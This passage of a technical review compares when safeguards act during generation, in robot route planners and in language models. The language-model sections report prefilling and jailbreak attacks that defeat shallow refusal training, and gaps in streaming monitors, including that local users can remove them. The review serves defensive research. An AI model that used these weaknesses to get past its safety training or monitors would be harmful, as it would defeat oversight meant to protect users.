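A later comparison by Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, did not reproduce SafeFlowMatcher's lead. In a maze task, SafeFlowMatcher scored 1.30 and SafeDiffuser 1.46, with no violations by either. In a block-stacking task, they scored 1.35 and 1.60. In a hopping task, SafeFlowMatcher slightly exceeded a height limit, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the relaxation in its constraint. The evidence that late correction avoids traps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks.

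### Tightening the constraint as noise falls

Between these two approaches is a constraint that every draft can meet at the start and that becomes strict by the end. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, add slack e to the barrier:

```
h_relaxed(x, t)  =  h(x) + e(t)

e(start)  ≥  max(0, −h(initial noise))        e(end)  =  0
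```

The safeguard then keeps h_relaxed from becoming negative. This resembles SafeDiffuser's rising threshold, but the correction also accounts for the random noise the sampler is about to add. If every step meets the finite-step condition exactly, the final output is certain to be safe. In practice the program solves a linear approximation, and Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound its error over a whole run. They observed no violations in their experiments.

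Even when a constraint tightens gradually, most of the correction can come early. In a test on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the constraint was that the trajectory obey the equations of motion. The safeguard did most of its correcting in the first 20% of the run and almost none after 40%. The initial slack was only just large enough for the noisy draft, so the draft needed correcting as soon as the constraint tightened.

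Gadginmath and colleagues argue that early corrections also distort the output least. Their bound on the distortion adds up ‖u‖²/g² over the steps, where u is the correction and g is the strength of the sampler's noise, so a correction of the same size adds a quarter as much when the noise is twice as strong. But the proof treats each correction as a fixed shift, while the safeguard's correction depends on the noise already drawn at that step. The proof therefore does not establish the bound for the method as it runs.

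Their comparison of schedules does not settle the question of timing either. They generated bedroom pictures that had to contain a given window, and measured how far the rest of the picture departed from the unconstrained model's output:

| Schedule for the slack | Slack left after 20% of the run | After 50% | FID outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 50% | 47.1 |
| Exponential, mild | 67% | 32% | 47.2 |
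| Exponential, strong | 53% | 18% | 47.2 |
| Cubic | 51% | 13% | 47.2 |

The paper describes the cubic schedule as tightening late, but under its formula the schedule loses slack fastest at the start. So none of the four schedules tests late tightening. The nearly equal FID scores show only that tightening somewhat faster early on made almost no difference to quality.

Huang and colleagues provide a more direct test of timing. Their planner, ASAP, takes only a few long steps. After each one, it moves any waypoint that falls short of the current threshold straight towards the nearest safe point, and it raises the threshold to zero by the last step. They compared this with two alternatives that used the same model and the same measure of distance:

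| When the planner corrects the route | Block-stacking score (4 steps) | Handover score, real robot (2 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Fully at every step | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| With a gradually rising threshold | 1.75 | 1.00 |

All three avoided every violation, so they differed only in how well the robot did its job. In the handover task, a robot arm passed an ice cream to a person without entering the space occupied by a juicer. Gradual tightening came first on both tasks, but the order of the other two changed. The stacking scores had standard deviations of about 0.8, and the main handover experiment used only 20 trials, so confirming the ranking would require more runs.

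### Taking later steps into account

The smallest correction at one step can make later steps harder, because it often leaves the route right at the edge of the obstacle. Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, choose the corrections for all steps together by minimising

```
∫ [ (λ/2)·‖u‖² + β·B(x, t) ] dt  +  cost of the finished route
```

where B grows without limit near the edge of the permitted region. The program runs the flow to the end, works out how each correction affected the total, adjusts them all and repeats. In the maze it does this 15 times. The weight on avoiding obstacles is proportional to the time left in the run, so it is highest at the start. But the permitted region also shrinks during the run. Each obstacle in effect starts as nothing and grows to about 97% of its true width.

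AegisFlow kept margins of 0.049 and 0.071 from the two maze obstacles, compared with 0.020 and 0.041 for SafeFlowMatcher in the same paper. Its average acceleration was also lower, at 50 compared with 66, and the two methods' scores were nearly equal. The wider margins are only modest evidence for planning ahead, because SafeFlowMatcher's margin depends partly on a setting that an operator could raise. AegisFlow took 44 seconds per route, while SafeFlowMatcher took about 4.

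On a robot-arm task with obstacles and forbidden zones, AegisFlow reached the goal safely in 98% of runs, and the unconstrained flow model did so in 22%. An existing method that enforces constraints during generation also reached 98%, but it took an average of 69 time steps, compared with 63 for AegisFlow. Liu and colleagues prove safety only for the exact optimum, while their program finds an approximation of it. They suggest adding an ordinary barrier correction as a backup.

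### Low-noise guidance in driving

In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use guidance at low noise for the opposite purpose, to make another car drive dangerously to test a planner. Their guidance relies on an approximation that is usually reliable only near the end of denoising, so they doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20 and placed more of them in the last tenth of the noise schedule.

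In simulated traffic, the guided car cut in and braked in front of two planners. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 4% to 23% for one and 26% for the other. Late guidance can therefore change driving behaviour substantially, although the simulation replans repeatedly, so small changes can add up. These are failure rates of planners under attack, so they don't show that low-noise guidance can prevent collisions.

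Pal and colleagues propose a different method for the planner's own route. It adjusts the predicted clean route, adds noise again and continues denoising. They demonstrated it only for keeping to a target speed and left collision avoidance to future work.

### When late correction fails

Late correction works better for routes than for images, partly because a slightly displaced waypoint is still valid. Moving a few waypoints by some centimetres rarely spoils a route, but correcting an image late in generation can leave visible damage.

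This holds only if the draft needs a small change. Suppose a route clips the top of the round obstacle, with consecutive waypoints at (−0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). Moving each to the nearest safe point widens the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.49, and the route bends round the obstacle. If the route instead runs close to the centre, with waypoints at (−0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1), the same correction moves them to opposite sides of the obstacle, 2 units apart, and the line between them passes through its centre. Both waypoints still satisfy h ≥ 0, so a check of waypoints alone would approve the route. A planner should also check the segments between waypoints.

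A draft route can also pass an obstacle on the wrong side. If it passes below the obstacle and a wall blocks that gap, the smallest correction pushes the waypoints towards the wall. The safe route lies above, but the barrier condition prevents waypoints outside the obstacle from crossing the obstacle to reach it. A small push can determine which side the route takes only before the two alternatives have separated during generation. After that, the planner has to discard the draft and generate another from new noise. Huang and colleagues point out that discarding unsafe routes becomes ineffective when the model rarely produces safe ones.

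Waiting until the robot is moving is even riskier. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compares two safeguards for a robot arm that follows instructions in everyday language. One checks each finished action just before the arm carries it out, which can force long detours or leave the arm stuck in front of an obstacle. The other predicts the result of the next ten actions at every denoising step and corrects those actions together, so the model can adapt the rest of the plan.

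The second safeguard avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs, compared with 77.9% for the first, and completed the task in 81.6%, compared with 68.1%. It acts during denoising and also considers ten actions instead of one, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Even with exact obstacle positions from the simulator, about one run in six with the second safeguard ended in a collision. It models each obstacle as a sphere and the gripper as an ellipsoid, but its constraint doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

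## Text generators: early tokens and early denoising steps

A route planner can revise a whole route before the robot moves, but an ordinary language model never changes a token it has written. A safeguard can stop generation or steer what comes next, but it cannot take back what the reader has already seen. Masked diffusion models, which fill in the words of an answer in any order, leave more room for correction.

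### Safety training that mostly changes the opening

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base versions, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token k of an answer, they measured how far the two versions' predictions differed:

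```
KL(k)  =  Σ  P_chat(v | request, first k−1 tokens)
          v
              · ln [ P_chat(v | request, first k−1 tokens)
                     / P_base(v | request, first k−1 tokens) ]
```

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the base model gives "Sorry" a 1% chance and the chat model gives it 99%, and the other tokens keep the same relative proportions, the divergence is 4.5. Identical predictions give 0. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

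Even a base model looks safe when its answer starts with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore achieve a low rate of harmful answers just by making such openings likely.

The weakness arises because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest, given that opening. If training cuts the first factor from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the second at 90%, harmful answers become rare, but an answer that starts with a harmful opening still continues harmfully 90% of the time. Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example answers don't start with harmful text and then refuse, and a model that nearly always refuses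 at once produces few harmful openings for the training to penalise.

The Llama 2 chat model produced harmful text in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Qi and colleagues then retrained the model on 256 examples of recovery, in which the answer switches to a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at the very start, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. This lowered the two rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

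The opening of a response also needs protection when customers retrain a model for their own purposes. After retraining on harmful examples, the Llama 2 chat model had an attack success rate of 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues penalized changes to the model's predictions during retraining, most heavily for the first five tokens, the rate was 4.6%.

### Refusing midway through an answer

Later work found that recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models on answers that already contained up to 2,500 harmful tokens. At 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 with recovery training refused to continue in only 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a strong commercial model at the time, refused in under 25% of cases after 100 tokens.

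Other training methods may affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, when suppression is totaled over the first 128 tokens. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The measurements stop at token 128, so they don't show whether the effect lasts for thousands of tokens.

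Zhang and colleagues instead make a temporary copy of the run partway through the answer and repeat the fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn, because safety training has taught chat models to refuse right after that marker. In the "rethinking" version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the system shows it and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. The other version generates no extra text and uses a linear classifier on the network's activations at the inserted marker to decide whether to stop.

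The table gives results for Gemma 2 with 500 harmful tokens in place. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers stopped | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training only | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Rethinking | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91–95% | 1.3% |
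| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 96–100% | 8.6% |
| Classifier at the inserted marker | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

(The refusals for the two classifiers and the marker method count only flags from the check itself, so the model's own refusals presumably come on top.)

Rethinking depends on how well the original safety training worked, and it did worse on a DeepSeek model where that training was weaker. The classifier still stopped nearly 100% of that model's harmful answers, so it can detect harmful text from the network's activations even when the model doesn't refuse.

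### Monitoring text as it appears

The marker classifier becomes more reliable as the answer grows, just as most image monitors become more reliable later in a run. Right after the prompt, activations at the marker overlap for harmful and harmless conversations, but they separate as more text is written. Activations at the last written token become less informative as the answer grows, which is why the method needs the marker.

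Checks are fast enough to run during generation. Each one takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, because the system reuses computations from the ongoing run. A separate guard model of similar size takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. Checking every 25 tokens cut the success rate of four kinds of attack prompt on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%.

As with image monitors, false alarms add up over repeated checks, and a long answer may be checked 100 times. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as wrongly refused if any check flagged it, so their low false-alarm rates already include this effect. But most of their harmless tests were exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks. Long conversations about medicine or crime would be a harder test.

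A streaming monitor also acts after text has been generated. If it checks every 100 tokens, a reader could see up to 100 harmful tokens before the system stops, unless the system holds back each stretch of text until the check is complete. The classifier needs access to the network's activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the classifier.

The marker classifier's resistance to retraining is encouraging. After 50 steps of retraining on harmless instructions, the model with recovery training refused to continue from 100 harmful tokens in about 10% of cases, down from 90% before retraining. The marker classifier still stopped over 99% of cases after 1,000 steps.

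### Sudden commitment in reasoning

A language model can also settle properties other than safety within a few tokens. In *Blink of an eye*, Li and colleagues ran a text version of the regeneration test. They cut off the end of a finished answer, had the model generate a new ending, and checked whether the result stayed the same.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received five sentences with two options each, such as whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across the ship. Over 10,000 generations, the chance of recovering the original choices rose sharply exactly where the text first revealed a choice, for example at the "P" of "Pirate". This matches the theory of critical windows, but the task's format makes any other result unlikely.

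The reasoning tests are more informative. They covered seven benchmarks, with 400 questions from each and 100 regenerations at every cut. Li and colleagues counted a critical window wherever the chance of getting the same final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, 42% of Llama's answers had a critical window, compared with 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen 2.5's.

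Answers with such a jump were correct less often, with gaps ranging from 3 percentage points for Qwen on one benchmark to 73 for Llama on another. However, the jumps may not cause the errors. On an easy question, a model gives the same correct answer wherever the cut falls, so no jump appears.

None of these tests involved harmful text, but Li and colleagues apply the same theory to it. If safe answers always begin with a refusal, the first few tokens separate them from harmful ones. Recovery training helps because a harmful opening can then also lead to a refusal, so the opening no longer determines the outcome. The split can also come much later, as in a demonstration they mention where Anthropic's Claude was writing code and switched to looking at pictures of Yellowstone. The two courses of action were the same until the first search.

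They also built detectors for attack prompts, using a probability ratio that the theory suggests. The detectors flagged attack prompts at 5 to 10 times the rate of harmless ones. If 2% of prompts were attacks, only 9% to 17% of the flags would be correct, so the detectors are too weak to block prompts on their own.

### Position and step in masked diffusion

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream begin with an answer that consists entirely of masks. At each denoising step, the usual procedure is:

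```
predict a token for every masked position
keep the k predictions with the highest confidence
return the other positions to masks
```

Commitment means keeping a token, and remasking means returning a position to a mask. In the standard procedure, a committed token stays for the rest of the run. Many systems also divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next.

An ordinary language model writes its answer in order, starting with the first token. A masked model may commit a token in the middle first and the opening token last, so "early" can refer to a token's position in the answer or to the step at which the model commits it.

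In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated Qi and colleagues' measurement at each denoising step of LLaDA. They used 150 harmful prompts and filled in the answers from left to right, by confidence or in random order. In all three orders, the safety-trained and base models differed greatly in the earliest steps and much less after that. In random order, the earliest steps can fall anywhere in the answer, so the effect of safety training must depend on how much text is already in place, not just on position.

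Position matters too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, placed a refusal sentence in the masked answer before the first step and varied only its position. The table shows the share of harmful responses from base models:

| Base model | No refusal sentence | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Three quarters of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86% | 8% | 35% | 42% |
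| Dream | 66% | 11% | 36% | 60% |

A refusal near the end of the answer still halved LLaDA's rate but barely helped Dream. A sentence agreeing to the request had the opposite effect on safety-trained models, and this effect was also strongest at the start.

In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) forced the first word to be "Sorry" at different points in a 64-step run. The earlier they did so, the more the attack success rate fell. Inserting the word early reduced the rate by about 22.6% more than inserting it in the middle of the run.

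Wang and colleagues ran a similar test that committed "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step if either word was the leading candidate for any masked position. For base models, most of the benefit was gone after step 8. This probably overstates the decline, because refusal words are leading candidates mainly in the first 8% of steps, so later interventions often had nothing to commit. The test with the forced "Sorry" doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that early steps have more influence.

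### Refusals that disappear before commitment

The same study found that unsafe runs often come close to a refusal. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe runs, a refusal word was the leading candidate for one of the first 16 positions at some step, but the model committed a refusal word in only 4% of unsafe runs, compared with 98% of safe ones. The main difference was how long the refusal signal lasted, which averaged 21 steps in safe runs and 7 in unsafe ones.

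Wang and colleagues therefore commit a refusal before it fades. Let R be the total probability of refusal words at a masked position, and C that of compliant words such as "Sure". In the early steps, their method commits the most likely refusal word if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

```
R ≥ τ
R ≥ C + δ
a refusal word is among the K most likely tokens
```

For LLaDA, τ is about 0.006, a level that refusal words seldom reach on harmless programming prompts. The method needs no retraining. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by less than 0.3 points. That test and the other one, sorting news articles by topic, contain little to refuse, so they provide little evidence about false refusals.

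The attack success rates in these studies aren't comparable. For unprotected LLaDA on HarmBench prompts modified by the same attack, Wang and colleagues report 40.5%, while Jeung and colleagues report 82.9%. Different judges and answer lengths could explain the gap.

### Early randomness and later repair

DiffuGuard addresses the choice of which tokens to commit. On an attack prompt, refusal and compliant words can both be likely at the same time, at different positions. Always keeping the most confident prediction can discard a refusal that is only slightly less confident. Li and colleagues therefore mix the confidence score with a random number between 0 and 1, and fade the randomness out over the N steps of the run:

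```
score  =  (1 − α) · confidence  +  α · random number

α at step n  =  α₀ · (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))
```

If α₀ is 0.3 and the run has 64 steps, α is 0.3 at the first step, about 0.15 at step 32 and zero at the last. The results on LLaDA show why it fades:

| How LLaDA selects tokens | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak prompts | Accuracy, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| By confidence | 24.0% | 74.7% |
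| At random | 20.7% | 63.9% |
| Constant randomness (α = 0.3) | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| Fading randomness | 21.0% | 71.7% |

Fading randomness was as safe as constant randomness and reduced accuracy less. The same was true for Dream. If both versions started from the same α, late randomness lowered accuracy without improving safety. The safety gain is small in any case, at three percentage points.

Most of DiffuGuard's protection against attacks designed for masked models comes from a repair after the first block. The method compares the network's activations for the full prompt with those for the bare request inside it. If the difference is large, which suggests that the surrounding text has distorted the network's response, the system masks a random part of the block again and regenerates it without allowing the original tokens there. On two sets of such attacks, the full method reduced the attack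 success rates on LLaDA from 94% to 60% and from 99% to 52%. Without the repair, they stayed at 90% and 98%. A real attacker won't supply the bare request separately, so an operator would first have to extract it from the prompt.

Across four models and six tests, the average attack success rate fell from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered it further to 14.7%, the headline figure, but the reminder alone lowered it to about 33%.

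### Training for every stage

Jeung and colleagues' method, also named A2D, retrains the model to output the end-of-text marker at every masked position in a harmful answer. Training masks a random share of each answer, from almost none to all, so the model learns to stop at any stage, whatever order it fills the positions in. On safe answers, it learns to restore the original words. The end marker works well because models already produce it in long runs to fill unused space. Using the word "the" instead gave similar protection but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 63.2 to 55.7.

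The table gives average attack success rates over five tests:

| Model | Original | Best competing training method | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 58.4% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

The improvement was largest where harmful text already surrounded the masks, with the rate falling from 82.9% to 1.3% for LLaDA and from 84.4% to zero for Dream. After training, the difference from the base model also stayed large in the later steps, and the protection held under all five decoding orders tested.

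With A2D, the models refused none of the harmless XSTest requests. On 70 longer requests that only look harmful, A2D lowered the number answered from 39 to 33 for LLaDA and from 10 to 9 for Dream, but raised it from 32 to 38 for LLaDA 1.5.

The probability of the end marker also works as a monitor, because it rises when the text turns harmful, and the model can then break off an answer it has begun. For openly harmful requests, Jeung and colleagues stop the run at the first step if the marker's probability at the leftmost position exceeds a threshold. They ignore later positions because a short harmless reply also leaves those empty. With a threshold of 0.9, refusals were 6 times as fast, and 1.6% of harmless requests were wrongly refused. At 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times as fast, with a modest rise in false refusals.

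### Adjusting the strength to the current state

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found that signs of harm in LLaDA's activations are weak early in the first block and strong towards its end. They therefore vary the strength of their safeguard at every step:

```
s  =  (average activation over the committed positions) · v_gate

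g  =  clip( (s − τ) / δ , 0 , 1 )

activation at each masked position  ←  activation + g · α · r · v_steer
```

The direction v_gate points from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, so s measures how harmful the current state looks. The clip function limits g to values between 0 and 1. LLaDA's threshold τ is 7.0. If δ were 2, a score of 6 would give no steering, 8 would give half strength, and 9 or more would give full strength. The direction v_steer points from unsafe answers towards refusals, α sets the maximum strength, and r adjusts for the scale of the activations. At the first step, before the model has committed any tokens, the method calculates s from the masked positions.

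Steering cannot change tokens that the model has already committed. In successful attacks, 80% of risky tokens still looked risky 32 steps after commitment. A small classifier therefore checks the answer once, after the first block (32 of 128 tokens). If it finds a problem, the method masks that block and 80% of the prompt, then regenerates both with steering on.

On three sets of requests, the average attack success rate for LLaDA fell from 41–50% to 23–26%. For Dream, it fell by only one to three percentage points, from about 20%. In the same tests, DiffuGuard lowered the rate for LLaDA but raised it sharply for Dream, with one average rising from 18.5% to 42.2%.

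The gate contributed less than its place in the design suggests. Lee and colleagues removed parts of the method in a test with LLaDA and an attack designed for masked models:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 85.5% |
| No detection | 84.0% |
| No masking of the prompt | 82.0% |
| No steering | 73.5% |
| Full method | 63.4% |

Without detection, which triggers the remasking, adaptive steering lowered the rate by only 1.5 points. The ablation doesn't include steering at constant strength, so it can't show that adapting the strength helps.

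The drawback of masking the prompt is that it removes most of the user's request. Raising the masked share from 60% to 100% cut Dream's attack success rate from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals on XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. But when the request is hidden, the model may give a useless answer without refusing, which the XSTest refusal rate doesn't measure.

An early check stopped more attacks than a late one. Attacks on Dream succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through the run, and 76% when it came at the end. If a late check still reopens only the first block, part of this gap reflects the later text that it leaves in place. Checking LLaDA after every block instead of once lowered the attack success rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, but required 39% more computation than an unprotected run, compared with 20% more for a single check. Lee and colleagues consider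 the extra checks unnecessary, but an operator worried about serious harm might well accept the added computation.

### How text differs from images

An image safeguard can shift the whole latent slightly at every step. A token can't be shifted slightly, so steering can change only the probabilities of words the model hasn't yet committed to. However, remasking lets the model replace a whole finished sentence. The new sentence needn't show any trace of the old one, whereas a late correction to an image often leaves visible damage. This advantage disappears if the reader has already seen the text.

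Text also has no counterpart to the falling spectrum of images, which makes layout emerge before texture. Training masks every token with the same probability, whatever its role in the answer, and the decoding rule determines the order in which tokens are generated. The operator controls this rule, and changing it can change the step at which a refusal appears. A safeguard that acts in a fixed window of steps therefore needs to be tested again whenever the rule changes.

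The most important difference for safety is that a harmful detail can enter late in an answer that began safely. A refusal and a full set of harmful instructions differ in almost every word, so a masked model's first steps determine which one it produces. But for texts that differ in a single position, the formula in *Blink of an eye* gives a critical window from 90% to 1% masked, nearly the whole run. A safe dose may differ from a lethal one by just one number, which the model can fill in at any step.
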